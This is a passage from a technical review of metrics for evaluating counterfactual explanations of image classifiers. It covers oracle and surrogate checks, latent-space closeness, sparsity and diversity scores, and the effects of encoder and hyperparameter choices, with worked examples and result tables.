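Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the metrics on three methods: a pixel search like that of Wachter and colleagues, the prototype method, and ECINN, which shifts an image's latent vector in an invertible network. They chose these methods to cover a range from small, unrealistic changes to larger, more realistic ones.

Their first dataset was FakeMNIST, which Hvilshøj and colleagues had built to test ECINN. It consists of MNIST digits with random labels. The first ten pixels of the left column encode the label, so an image with label 5 has a white sixth pixel, whatever digit it shows. Only these pixels, fewer than 2% of the image, carry information about the label, so a good counterfactual should move the white dot and leave the digit unchanged.

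One LVS oracle predicted the new labels and another predicted the digits. ECINN scored high on the new labels and zero on the digits. The pixel search and the prototype method scored lower on the new labels and high on the digits, because they had altered the digits unnecessarily.

The oracle score revealed less about this fault. The pixel search changed the classifier's decision on 68.1% of the images, and the oracle agreed with 88.3% of those changes, even though many of the edits also altered the digit. An oracle that responds only to the dot will agree with any edit that moves the dot, whatever else the edit changes.

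The digits in FakeMNIST don't help to predict the labels, so a classifier should ignore them, but an ordinary network may still respond to changes in them. If it does, some of the counterfactuals that altered digits accurately showed what that network responds to. ECINN's clean edits came from a different network, because ECINN can only explain invertible networks.

### The same images with different scores

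Hvilshøj and colleagues generated one set of counterfactuals on ordinary MNIST and evaluated it twice, first with pixel values scaled from −0.5 to 0.5 and then from 0 to 1. They trained new evaluation networks for each scale.

| Method | IM2 × 100, scale −0.5 to 0.5 | IM2 × 100, scale 0 to 1 | Oracle score, scale −0.5 to 0.5 | Oracle score, scale 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0.55 | 2.46 | 73.4% | 48.3% |
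| Prototype method | 0.53 | 1.94 | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| ECINN | 0.17 | 1.47 | 93.1% | 91.9% |

Lower IM2 scores are better, and ECINN has the lowest score on either scale. But if one paper reported 0.53 for the prototype method and another reported 1.47 for ECINN, a reader would conclude that the prototype method was better. Scores differ between the scales partly because IM2 divides by the sum of absolute pixel values. A black pixel adds 0.5 to that sum on the first scale and nothing on the second, and MNIST images are mostly black. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that published IM2 scores differed by about a factor of ten between two papers using these two scales, and they think normalisation partly explains the difference.

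The oracle score also depends on the choice of oracle. The pixel search lost 25 points although its images had not changed. The three methods stayed in the same order, however. The order was also the same when Hvilshøj and colleagues trained ten evaluation networks from different random starting weights, and the differences between the methods were statistically significant. But all ten networks had the same architecture, so the test does not show whether another kind of oracle would produce the same order.

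The older metrics sometimes gave better scores to less convincing counterfactuals. In one attempt to turn a 7 into a 9, an image that still looked like a 7 had a distance score about ten times better than one that looked like a 9. IM2 gave an almost black image a better score than a readable 8, perhaps because an autoencoder can easily reconstruct an image with little in it. FID, computed here with a small network instead of Inception, was better for the pixel search (50.2) than for ECINN (90.7), although the target digits were easier to recognise in ECINN's images.

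### Results on faces

The third dataset was CelebA-HQ, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and the task was to add or remove makeup. The distance in this table is the sum of the L1 and L2 distances.

| Method | Flip rate | Distance | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 96.1% | 147 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| Prototype method | 81.1% | 344 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
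| ECINN | 99.3% | 684 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

The three methods had almost equal IM1 and IM2 scores, and ECINN ranked last on both, although its images looked the most realistic. It ranked first on FID and the oracle score. The LVS results were similar. ECINN had the largest effect on the predictions for makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, and only a small effect on the predictions for smiling and high cheekbones. The prototype method had less effect on the predictions for all these labels, which suggests that its changes mainly affected the network it was explaining.

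Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that the oracle score identifies the better counterfactuals. But the pixel search, whose edits resemble adversarial changes, scores only 7 points below ECINN. The prototype method scores 50 points below the pixel search, although the researchers describe the two methods' images as similar in visual quality in most cases. So the oracle score must depend on something besides how visible a change is.

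The networks may partly explain this. The pixel search and the prototype method explained the same conventional network, while ECINN explained an invertible one. The oracle had the same architecture as the conventional network and differed only in its random starting weights. Adversarial changes transfer most easily between networks of the same architecture, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), so the pixel search's score with this oracle was probably too high. ECINN's edits had to transfer to a different kind of network, which makes its lead more impressive.

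Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may come from the networks rather than the methods. They wanted to study the metrics, not to find the best method. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), which compares counterfactual methods for graphs such as molecular structures, shows how large such an effect can be. Replacing only the classifier under study, with the same data and metric definitions, changed one method's flip rate from 98.4% to 68.8%.

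### Counting the failures

Väth and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the formula for the oracle score counts agreement between the two classifiers on any class. If the score is computed over all attempts, including failed ones, a method that returned every image unchanged would score well, because both classifiers would usually still output the original class. Väth and colleagues prefer oracle target accuracy, the share of all edited images that the oracle assigns to the target class.

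That measure has the opposite fault, because it ignores the classifier under study. In the control run, a network with random weights assigned none of the images to the target class, yet each trained network in the committee of oracles assigned between 14% and 23% of them to that class. The visible features in the images came from DVCE's robust classifier. An adequate check therefore has to require that both the classifier under study and the second classifier assign an image to the target class.

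Bender and colleagues did this in 2025 with the non-adversarial rate (NA). They train a surrogate s to imitate the classifier under study, starting from different random weights, and count how many of the flips it repeats:

NA = (number of counterfactuals that flip both f and s) / (number that flip f)

In 2026, Bender and colleagues added the non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR), which divides by the number of factual images, N:

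NAFR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ₙ) = y′ₙ] · 1[s(x′ₙ) = y′ₙ]

Each bracket equals 1 if that network outputs the target class and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only if both networks output the target class. With one attempt per image, NAFR is the flip rate multiplied by NA. With several attempts, NAFR uses the attempt with the highest target-class probability under f.

Methods can rank in opposite orders on the two rates. In the 2025 tests on artificial squares, the surrogate repeated all of ACE's flips (an NA of 100%) and only 28.4% of DiME's. But ACE had flipped only 3.4% of the images and DiME 31.9%, so both networks confirmed flips for 3.4% of all images with ACE and 9.1% with DiME. In the 2026 tests on blond hair, a plain diffusion autoencoder had an NA of 95.4% but an NAFR of only 53.6%.

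*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* gives a similar warning about graphs. One method has a perfect NA but flips only 29.0% of the graphs. Another has an NA of 96.6% and flips 88.8%, so its flips are confirmed for about 86% of all graphs.

A user who already has a flipped image will care more about NA, since it estimates how likely the image is to flip another network's prediction too. Someone choosing a method needs NAFR, because a method that fails on most images explains little about the classifier. If a method flips no images, NA is zero divided by zero, which Bender and colleagues record as 0.

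SCE, the diffusion method with a smoothed surrogate, takes its gradients from an imitation of the classifier. Using another imitation as the second network may therefore favour SCE over methods that use the classifier directly. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026), which tests whether counterfactuals stay valid after a model changes, uses a stricter procedure. It fixes the counterfactuals before running them on eight families of changed models, none of which the methods could use to generate the counterfactuals or choose settings.

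### Adversarial changes that transfer

The check can fail because many adversarial changes transfer between networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces this to the data. Real images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns, so a change that exploits them in one network will work on the others too. If the second hair network had scored images as 2a + b + 12c, lowering c to −0.21 would have lowered the score to about 2.5, and the faint pattern would have passed the check.

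By this account, a change that transfers to a second classifier may accurately explain the first and still be useless to a person, who cannot see what changed. Testing on more networks would not help much if they all learned the same pattern from the same data.

Some evidence supports the original assumption. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) compares changes designed to fool ordinary classifiers with changes designed to fool robust ones, which are trained to resist small perturbations. The changes made with robust classifiers transferred more often, so relying on more robust features does help. But the largest gains came from networks that were only slightly robust, and a feature can be robust enough to transfer while still being too faint for a person to notice.

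The number of classes also affects how well the check works. The 2017 survey reports that adversarial changes aimed at a particular class transfer much less often than those that only have to leave the original class, which suggests the check is more reliable on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. With a smile classifier, the two kinds of change are the same, because an image that leaves one class must enter the other. The check is therefore probably weaker on the two-class face tasks that many papers use, and the pixel search's 82.8% on CelebA-HQ is consistent with this.

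Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a universal adversarial pattern, one that fools every classifier trained on the same data, would pass both of their metrics, NA and NAFR. The masks and textures that SCE painted onto faces come close to this, since they also worked on the surrogate. Those edits were visible, so the problem is not limited to imperceptible noise. An edit whose effect carries over to a second network may still produce a picture that doesn't make sense.

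The check also does not require the counterfactual to resemble the factual image. Bender and colleagues note that a method that always returns a typical example of the target class gets a perfect NAFR. Of the three deliberately bad methods used earlier to test the standard metrics, the check reliably detects only the one that returns an unchanged copy, which scores 0. It detects adversarial attacks only when they fail to transfer to the second classifier, and it never detects the method that returns a typical example.

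### Faithful edits that fail the check

A second network can also reject a correct explanation. An oracle trained on more varied photographs may respond only to hair, so a darker background that changes the classifier's prediction will not change the oracle's. This lowers the method's oracle score.

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an oracle of this kind, trained on more representative data so that it does not rely on the confounder. The oracle serves as a teacher for repairing the classifier, and its disagreement with the classifier is useful because it shows that an edit changed the decision without changing the true class. The paper also notes that such an oracle is mostly a research tool, since anyone who had the better data should train the classifier on it directly.

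Väth and colleagues similarly argue that the low oracle scores in their study should reduce trust in the classifiers, which apparently depend on features that don't define the class, rather than count against the counterfactual method. But a low score can also result from the method searching poorly. Running several methods on the same classifier helps separate the two explanations, since a fault in the classifier should affect every method.

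A surrogate avoids much of this problem because it learns from the classifier's outputs, which reflect any shortcuts the classifier uses. Like DiDAE's linear copy, it may still learn a different rule from the classifier's if the shortcut and the true feature nearly always occur together in its training images. Adding a few images in which only one of them occurs would make this less likely.

A surrogate and an unbiased oracle together give more information than either alone. In the table below, the surrogate gives each image a score of 2a + b − 4c, and the oracle outputs "blond" when a is above 1. Each edit changes one quantity of the factual image and flips the prediction of the classifier under study.

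| Edit | Surrogate | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Hair darkened to a = 0.95 | not blond | not blond |
| Background darkened to b = −1.1 | not blond | blond |
| Faint pattern lowered to c = −0.21 | blond | blond |

A counterfactual that exploits a shortcut should flip the surrogate's prediction as well as the original classifier's, but not the oracle's. An adversarial pattern that transferred only to the surrogate would produce the same result, so someone still has to look at the image to tell the two cases apart.

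## Metrics computed in a latent space

A second classifier can show whether an edit's effect carries over to another network, but it doesn't show how much of the image's content changed, or whether the edit altered one semantic factor or five. Latent-space metrics try to measure this with an encoder e. They encode the factual image x and the counterfactual x′ and subtract:

Δ = e(x′) − e(x)

The length of Δ measures how far the content moved, and the relative sizes of its coordinates show whether the edit concentrated on one factor. The direction of Δ shows which factors changed, and so whether they are the ones the classifier mostly uses.

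Pixel distance can be a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. For example, in a 64 × 64 image with a white 8 × 8 square on a black background, moving the square eight pixels to the right gives an L1 distance of 128. Brightening the background by 0.1 gives 403, although a person would call each of these a single change. Noise that shifts every pixel by 0.03 gives 123, almost the same as moving the square. In the latent space of an encoder with one coordinate for the square's position and one for the background's brightness, moving the square or brightening the background would change one coordinate, and the noise would change almost nothing.

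In the hair example, an ideal encoder returns hair lightness, a, and background brightness, b. The factual image is at (2, 1). The nearest counterfactual changes (a, b) by Δ = (−0.8, −0.4), the hair edit by (−1, 0) and the background edit by (0, −2).

### Closeness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Counterfactual Image Generation Using Mahalanobis Distance with Distribution Preferences*, measure the squared length of Δ in the feature space of the classifier under study:

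Fe-Dist = ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖²

E is the classifier without its final layer. They compared five methods on MNIST, using three simple classifiers with 64 features each. On the first classifier, three of the methods changed the pixels by nearly the same amount but the features by very different amounts:

| Method | Pixel distance | Feature distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 6.62 | 6.64 | 72% |
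| Prototype method | 6.76 | 8.22 | 76% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6.75 | 3.86 | 94% |

Feature distance measures something that pixel distance does not, but a smaller value isn't always better. The final layer is linear, so the decision changes only when the features cross a flat boundary, and the distance to that boundary is the minimum they must move. In the hair example, the minimum squared distance is 0.8. An adversarial change that stops at the boundary may get as close to this minimum as any visible edit, while an edit that continues until the change is easy to see scores worse.

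Other metrics use the cosine of the angle between the two encoded images:

cos(e(x), e(x′)) = e(x)·e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖)

SimSiam similarity, or S³, is the cosine similarity between the vectors that the SimSiam network gives the original image and its counterfactual. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. SimSiam is trained without labels to give similar vectors to two cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph. On ImageNet's zebras and sorrel horses, Luu and colleagues report a score of 0.38 for DVCE and 0.86 for their own method, ECED, when it explains a ResNet-50, although DVCE's L1 distance was less than twice ECED's. ACE with an L1 penalty scored 0.92 but flipped only 47% of decisions, against 98.5% for ECED. An unchanged copy of the image gets a perfect score, as it does with pixel distance.

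Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, which matters in the hair example. The nearest counterfactual, (1.2, 0.6), is 0.6 times the factual image's vector, so its cosine similarity is 1, the same as for an unchanged image. The hair edit scores 0.95 and the background edit 0.60. Unlike distances, these values also depend on which image is at the origin.

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* uses the same cosine to measure proximity in OmniBind, a model that, like CLIP, places images and text in one space. It explains a classifier of private and public photographs by subtracting a concept's direction, a vector of length 1, from the image's vector. If the image's vector also has length 1, the score reduces to

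proximity = √((1 − c)/2)

where c is the cosine between the image and the concept. Removing a concept unrelated to the image (c = 0) scores 0.71, and removing one with c = 0.3 scores 0.59. The score is therefore lower for concepts that are more strongly present in the photograph. The method compensates by removing only concepts that it has found in a description of the image.

Counterfactual Latent Divergence (CLD) compares the edit with the distances between real images. Melistas and colleagues use a modified version of a metric that Pedro Sanchez and Sotirios Tsaftaris introduced in 2022. They train a separate VAE, whose encoder turns each image into a normal distribution with a mean and a spread, and measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions. If both have a spread of 0.5, a difference of 1 between the means gives a divergence of 2. With a spread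 of 0.1, it gives 50, so a shift counts for more when the encoder is more certain. The score is

CLD = log( w₁ exp(p) + w₂ exp(q) )

Here p is the share of real target-class images that are at least as close to the factual image as the counterfactual is, and q is the share of original-class images that are at least as far from the factual image as the counterfactual is. Lower values are better, so the counterfactual should be further from the factual image than other images of the original class are, but closer than real images of the target class.

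This works if the classes are far apart, but not for an edit such as removing a smile. Two photographs of different people usually differ much more than two photographs of one person with and without a smile. A good smile edit would therefore be closer to the original than nearly every real image of either class, giving p near 0 and q near 1. With both weights at 0.5, its CLD is about 0.62, the same as for an unchanged copy. If distances to the two classes have the same distribution, a photograph of a different person at the median distance gets a better score of 0.5.

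Published CLD scores also vary little. On MNIST digits with altered thickness and brightness, the hierarchical VAE scored 0.272 and the GAN 0.286. But when asked for a different digit, the hierarchical VAE produced it 97% of the time and the GAN only 45%. Melistas and colleagues compared causal image generators, so these results don't show how CLD would rank explanation methods.

Another choice is whether the distance should account for correlations in the data. The Mahalanobis distance does so with the covariance matrix Σ:

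d(x, x′) = √( Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ )

Suppose hair and background each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the distance takes this correlation into account. The counterfactual that was previously nearest stays at a distance of 0.89, but the distance of the hair edit rises from 1 to 1.67 and that of the background edit from 2 to 3.33. The nearest counterfactual now changes hair by −0.68 and background by −0.63, although the classifier gives hair twice the weight. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a distance of this kind for tabular data and for the pixels of clothing images, measured from a point between the factual input and the average of the data. Such a distance favours counterfactuals that resemble real examples, so it penalises edits that separate correlated factors, which a developer looking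 for a shortcut needs.

### Sparsity and diversity

A sparse edit can be large, and a small edit can be spread over many factors, so *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* recommends measuring both properties. For image classifiers, Bender and colleagues used this sparsity score in 2025:

sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

The average leaves out the largest coordinate. In 2026, Bender and colleagues replaced it with Hoyer sparsity, where d is the number of coordinates:

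sparsity = ( √d − ‖Δ‖₁/‖Δ‖₂ ) / ( √d − 1 )

Both scores are 1 when only one coordinate changes and 0 when all change equally. For the nearest counterfactual, the absolute changes add up to 1.2 and the length of Δ is 0.894, so their ratio is 1.342. The counterfactual's Hoyer sparsity is therefore (1.414 − 1.342)/0.414, or about 0.18.

| Counterfactual | Distance | Cosine similarity | Sparsity, 2025 formula | Hoyer sparsity |
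|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Hair only | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Background only | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

Both closeness measures rank the nearest counterfactual first, while both sparsity scores rank the other two above it. The hair edit and the background edit get the same sparsity scores, although the background edit is twice as large and so scores worse on distance.

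Hoyer sparsity depends strongly on the number of coordinates, so values from encoders of different sizes are not comparable. If the nearest edit scores 0.18 in an encoder with 2 coordinates, the same edit scores 0.94 in an encoder with 40 coordinates when the other 38 do not change. In practice, an encoder rarely returns exact zeros, and small changes lower the score. If one of 40 coordinates changes by 1, the score is 1 when the other 39 stay fixed, but 0.66 when each of them drifts by 0.05.

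Hoyer sparsity does not depend on the length of Δ, so even an edit that users cannot see gets a score. For example, an adversarial change that barely affects the encoder's output, with Δ = (0.01, 0.001), has a sparsity of 0.77, which indicates a fairly concentrated edit. Reporting the length of Δ beside its sparsity would expose such cases.

Diversity compares two counterfactuals of the same image through their difference vectors:

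diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

The hair edit and the background edit are perpendicular, so their diversity is 1. The nearest counterfactual has a diversity of 0.11 with the hair edit and 0.55 with the background edit. Diversity can go up to 2, but the highest values aren't necessarily the best. For example, suppose one edit darkens the hair by 2 and brightens the background by 2, and another lightens the hair by 1 and darkens the background by 4. Both reach the decision boundary, and their diversity is 1.86. The pair of single-factor edits has a lower diversity but is much easier to interpret.

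The cosine between text encodings can be even harder to interpret. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* computes diversity from the encoded names of the removed concepts, but synonyms of "car" have an average cosine similarity of only 0.35 in that space. Two explanations that use different words for the same object could therefore score 0.65 for diversity, so a high score doesn't show that the classifier's decision depends on several different concepts.

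Bender and colleagues average diversity only over images for which both attempts flipped the classifier. In the 2026 results on artificial squares, SCE's diversity averaged 73.3% over four runs with a standard deviation of 42.4, which is what three runs near 98% and one at 0 would give. DiDAE averaged 66.1% with a standard deviation of 38.3, consistent with three runs near 88% and one at 0. Probably no individual run scored close to its method's average.

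### Whether the edit follows the classifier

An edit can be small and sparse but change a factor that the classifier seldom uses. Bender and colleagues' 2025 dominant rate tests for this when the image has two competing features:

DR = R_actual / R_true

R_true is the rate at which the dominant feature outweighs the other in the classifier's decisions, and R_actual is the rate at which the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. The paper treats a higher ratio of R_actual to R_true as better, but the ratio can exceed 100%. SCE reached 103.9% on the artificial squares, so its edits favoured the dominant feature slightly more often than the classifier did.

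The 2026 version, called unbiasedness, penalises errors in both directions. It first looks at images in which the two features point to different classes. The feature that the classifier follows more often is the dominant one, m*, and ν is the share of these images in which the classifier follows it. The score is then

r = (1/ν) · P( |Δ| in m* ≥ |Δ| in the other feature )

unbiasedness = exp(−|ln r|)

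The last line equals r when r is below 1 and 1/r when it is above 1, so a dominant rate of 125% would become an unbiasedness of 80%.

In the hair example, suppose that hair or background points to "blond" when its value is above 1. Suppose also that in the conflicting images one value is above 1 and the other below it, by independent amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The classifier gives hair twice the weight, so its prediction matches the hair in three quarters of these images, and ν is 0.75. A method that returns the nearest counterfactual changes hair more than background in every image, so its r is 1.33 and its unbiasedness is 0.75, the same as for a method that edits only the hair. A method that edits only the background has an unbiasedness of 0, even though its edits are valid and show that the classifier does depend on the background.

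If a method returns one hair edit and one background edit for every image, r and unbiasedness are both 0.67. This pair has the ideal diversity of 1, but its unbiasedness is lower than that of hair edits alone. An unbiasedness of 1 would require three quarters of the edits to change mainly the hair.

As a baseline, an explainer whose edits favour either feature at random has r = 0.5/ν. The dominant feature wins at least half of the conflicts by definition, so ν is at least 0.5 and the random explainer scores between 50% and 100%. On the tissue slides in the 2026 tests, DiME scored 43.6% and FastDiME 42.2%, both worse than chance. Whether DiDAE's 56.8% is better than chance depends on ν.

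### Which encoder to use

Every score so far assumes an encoder that returns hair and background as separate coordinates with comparable scales. The next table gives Hoyer sparsity for two other encoders whose outputs contain the same information. One multiplies the background coordinate by three, and the other rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so its coordinates are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

| Counterfactual | Original axes | Background × 3 | Axes turned by 45° |
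|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Hair only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Background only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rotating the axes reverses the ranking and gives both single-factor edits the worst possible score. Distance and diversity stay the same because rotation preserves lengths and angles. Stretching the background axis keeps single-factor edits sparse but makes the hair edit the closest of the three, at a distance of 1, compared with 1.44 for the edit that was closest before. It also changes unbiasedness, because that previously closest edit now appears to change the background more than the hair. Sparsity and unbiasedness therefore need an encoder whose axes represent named factors, while distance and diversity need only a sensible scale.

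The classifier's own layers show what it responds to, including shortcuts that no other network has learned. These layers also respond to adversarial changes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a plain pixel search and PIECE, which edits features and then generates an image, changed the pixels by nearly the same distance (9.28 and 9.35), but the pixel search moved the features much further (13.05 compared with 8.00). The axes of a latent space have no names, and because each classifier has a different space, distances cannot be compared between methods that explain different classifiers.

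A generator's latent space omits many adversarial patterns, but its scale is arbitrary and its encoder may lose small details such as earrings. Evaluators should compute the metric from an encoding of the finished image rather than from the method's target latent vector. For example, DiDAE's re-encoding check rejected 17 of the 109 decoded water-jet edits that flipped the real classifier.

General pretrained encoders such as SimSiam and CLIP are convenient because the same network can score every method, but which image changes they miss depends on their training. SimSiam is trained to give similar vectors to recoloured copies of a photograph, so its vectors may hardly change when the background gets darker. An edit that exposes a classifier's dependence on background brightness could then get a nearly perfect closeness score, and the direction of such a small Δ would be mostly noise.

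An oracle encoder has named axes, but someone has to choose them. In 2025, Bender and colleagues described faces by 40 attributes predicted by a separate network. In 2026 they used only blondness and apparent sex. The published scores for blond hair, in per cent, changed considerably:

| Method | Sparsity, 2025 | Sparsity, 2026 | Diversity, 2025 | Diversity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 79.3 | 29.5 | 75.5 | 22.8 |
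| ACE | 75.8 | 46.7 | 46.6 | 20.1 |
| DiME | 72.3 | 47.4 | 51.9 | 25.0 |
| FastDiME | 72.2 | 35.3 | 39.2 | 29.1 |

SCE fell from first place for sparsity in 2025 to last in 2026. The encoder and the sparsity formula both changed between the two years, and the 2026 classifier was trained on data in which hair colour almost always matched sex. SCE also dropped from first to third for diversity, even though the diversity formula stayed the same. SCE's 2025 sparsity score can't be meaningfully compared with another method's score from 2026.

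For the artificial squares, the 2026 oracle reads both brightness values directly from the known position of the square, so it is exact. For faces and tissue slides, Bender and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on balanced data until they were over 90% accurate in every group. The tissue oracle returns the probability of a tumour and the intensity of the staining. Hoyer sparsity and unbiasedness both assume that a change of 0.2 on one axis is as large as a change of 0.2 on the other. High accuracy doesn't establish this, because it shows only that an oracle can separate the classes.

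An oracle can also respond to edits that make no sense to a person. Bender and colleagues warn that if an adversarial pattern passes the second-classifier check, it could also score well on diversity, sparsity and unbiasedness.

### Scoring a method in the space it edits

Zhang and colleagues' method first looks for a small change in the classifier's features that gives the target class. It then uses a GAN to search for an image whose features match the result and whose pixels stay close to the factual image. Fe-Dist measures distance in the same features, so the method's low score mainly shows that its search worked, not that a person would find the digits closer to the originals.

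The search minimises a modified Mahalanobis distance that gives extra weight to features whose values differ most between the two classes. Changing a feature with more weight adds more to the distance, so the formula as written, with a positive weight, would discourage changes to the features that separate the classes.

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* has the same problem with diversity. From the best candidates, it selects the set of concepts whose text encodings are least similar, then reports diversity as one minus the cosine similarity of those encodings. It also measures proximity in the same space where it makes its edits. Because it never produces an image, the result can't be checked with another encoder.

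The connection is less direct for DiDAE. Its dictionary for faces comes from CelebA's attribute labels, and the oracle encoder learned from the same labels. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that this aligns the oracle's axes with DiDAE's edits and favours DiDAE on diversity, sparsity and unbiasedness, but they found no independent encoder reliable enough to replace it. DiDAE's dictionary for tissue slides was learned without labels and doesn't have this advantage, so comparing results on the two datasets gives some idea of the effect.

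| Dataset | Metric | DiDAE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Diversity | 71.8% | 29.1% |
| Faces | Sparsity | 61.1% | 47.4% |
| Tissue slides | Diversity | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Tissue slides | Sparsity | 31.5% | 47.6% |

DiDAE's large lead on faces shrinks or disappears on tissue slides. Some of the difference must come from the data, since every method had low diversity on the slides. Sharing labels with the oracle also doesn't guarantee the best score. On the artificial squares, DiDAE's dictionary also came from the known factors, but its sparsity was the lowest of any method that flipped any of the classifier's predictions. The face results are still weak evidence that DiDAE makes sparser or more diverse edits in general.

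A fairer test would use an encoder trained on separate annotations made by people who had no part in building the dictionary. If that is impossible, scoring the same images with several encoders would at least show whether the ranking depends on which encoder is used.

### Checks on the metrics

If a metric measures the property it is named after, removing the part of a method designed to improve that property should lower the score. Bender and colleagues' 2025 ablation of SCE on the artificial squares provides such a check. The last column shows the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared after a simulated user repaired it with the counterfactuals.

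| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| Without the sparsity steps | 100.0% | 61.7% | 6.5% | 68.7% |
| Without the lock on earlier edits | 98.0% | 94.0% | 7.4% | 89.9% |
| Without the smoothed classifier | 2.0% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |

As expected, removing the sparsity steps lowered sparsity, and removing the lock lowered diversity, by 88 points. The repair became only slightly less effective without the lock. This dataset has one main shortcut, the background, so a second kind of counterfactual may add little. The version without the smoothed classifier flipped 2% of images. Its sparsity score on those images was perfect, but its counterfactuals repaired nothing.

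Because the scores average over different subsets of images, Bender and colleagues also recommend plotting every attempt on the oracle's two axes. The plot shows whether edits cross the decision boundary, whether they run parallel to an axis, and whether two attempts go in different directions. In 2026, it showed that both attempts by the plain diffusion autoencoder on faces followed the same diagonal, while DiDAE's ran along separate axes. The plot uses the same oracle as the scores, so it shares the oracle's bias towards DiDAE, but it always includes failed attempts.

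Williams and colleagues used their distance in four existing search methods on four tabular datasets and measured the share of each counterfactual's five nearest real examples that had the target label. The share rose in all 16 combinations of method and dataset. They then showed people pairs of explanations and asked which was more satisfying. On credit data, participants leaned towards the new method, but the preference was not statistically significant. On a synthetic dataset about lung cancer, they leaned towards DiCE, a method that looks for small and diverse changes.

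Participants cited detail more often than sparsity as a reason for their choices. In the 430 comparisons on credit data, 28 choices cited more detail as the main reason and 2 cited fewer changes. In 573 comparisons on income data, at least 40 cited more detail or something similar and 8 cited fewer changes. These participants were reading lists of personal characteristics, where every change is named. A sparse edit may help more in an image, where the viewer first has to find the changes and work out what they have in common.

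## Hyperparameters, target classes and repeated runs

Nearly every counterfactual method has hyperparameters, which are numbers set before it runs, such as the weight of a distance penalty. Hyperparameter settings, the choice of target class, and chance in a single run can each change where a method ranks in a results table as much as replacing it with another method would.

### How settings change the scores

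The effect of the distance weight can be worked out exactly for the invented hair classifier, which scores an image 2a + b and labels it "blond" above 3. Suppose a search aims for a score of 1, well inside "not blond", and minimises

(score − 1)² + λ · distance²

The factual image at (2, 1) starts with a score of 5, and the best edit for each λ is:

| λ | Final score | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
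| 1 | 1.67 | 1.49 | not blond |
| 4 | 2.78 | 0.99 | not blond |
| 6 | 3.18 | 0.81 | blond |

The edit gets steadily smaller as λ rises, but at λ = 5 it stops changing the decision. Across a whole dataset, the success rate falls gradually. At λ = 6, the search still succeeds for images with a starting score below 4.67, which need the smallest edits anyway. A paper that averages distance over only the successful counterfactuals would therefore report a lower average both because the edits are smaller and because the remaining images are easier.

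Guidance strength works in the opposite direction. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adapts a text-to-image diffusion model to causal counterfactuals, tested a range of guidance scales on 400 CelebA validation images. Stronger guidance helped a separate predictor recognise the requested attributes, but past a certain point it added little, while FID and Counterfactual Latent Divergence (CLD) rapidly got worse. Strong guidance can also make flips less likely to transfer to a second classifier. For graphs, *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* reports that the share of flips that transferred fell from 94.4% to 87.9% across three increasing strengths.

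*DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents, varied several settings together. Weights of 0.8 for the classifier and 0.2 for distance made L1 and realism much worse, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 severely reduced the flip rate, so the usable range was narrow. The noise level mattered less. Starting the denoising at step 60 instead of step 100 kept the edits closer to the original images and more realistic, but flipped slightly fewer decisions. The final experiments used step 100 to keep the flip rate higher.

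More search steps can also raise validity at the expense of realism, as they did for DiVE in the DiME comparison.

Because of these trade-offs, a table row describes a method at only one setting. Oueslati and colleagues instead plot flip rate against error for a range of edit strengths. At any given flip rate, their concept-based method, C-VCE, changed the pixels less than the latent version of DVCE did. As latent DVCE's flip rate approached 100%, its sFID, a variant of FID, rose above 24. Readers can use such a plot to choose a method for the flip rate they need, and the best choice may differ between 80% and 99%.

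### The 2023 study on ImageNet

In 2023 Väth and colleagues measured how much individual design choices matter in a diffusion search like DVCE. They took 50 validation photographs from each of six ImageNet classes, including cheetah, burrito and coral reef, and edited each one towards eleven target classes. They repeated this for seven classifiers, including the network with random weights, and for all four combinations of two components switched on or off. This produced 92,400 images and took about two days on four large graphics cards.

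They also reduced the usual metrics to a minimal set of four: flip rate, oracle target accuracy, LPIPS and FID. They left out the share of images that stay in the original class because it is mainly useful while developing a method, and pixel distances because these match human perception poorly. Their FID uses only 64 features and comes out at around 1, so it can't be compared with values from other papers.

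Since any single oracle can be wrong, the other classifiers in the study served together as oracles, but they often disagreed. Of the images the search produced to explain ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the robust classifier assigned 28% to the target class, while Swin, a transformer, assigned 54%.

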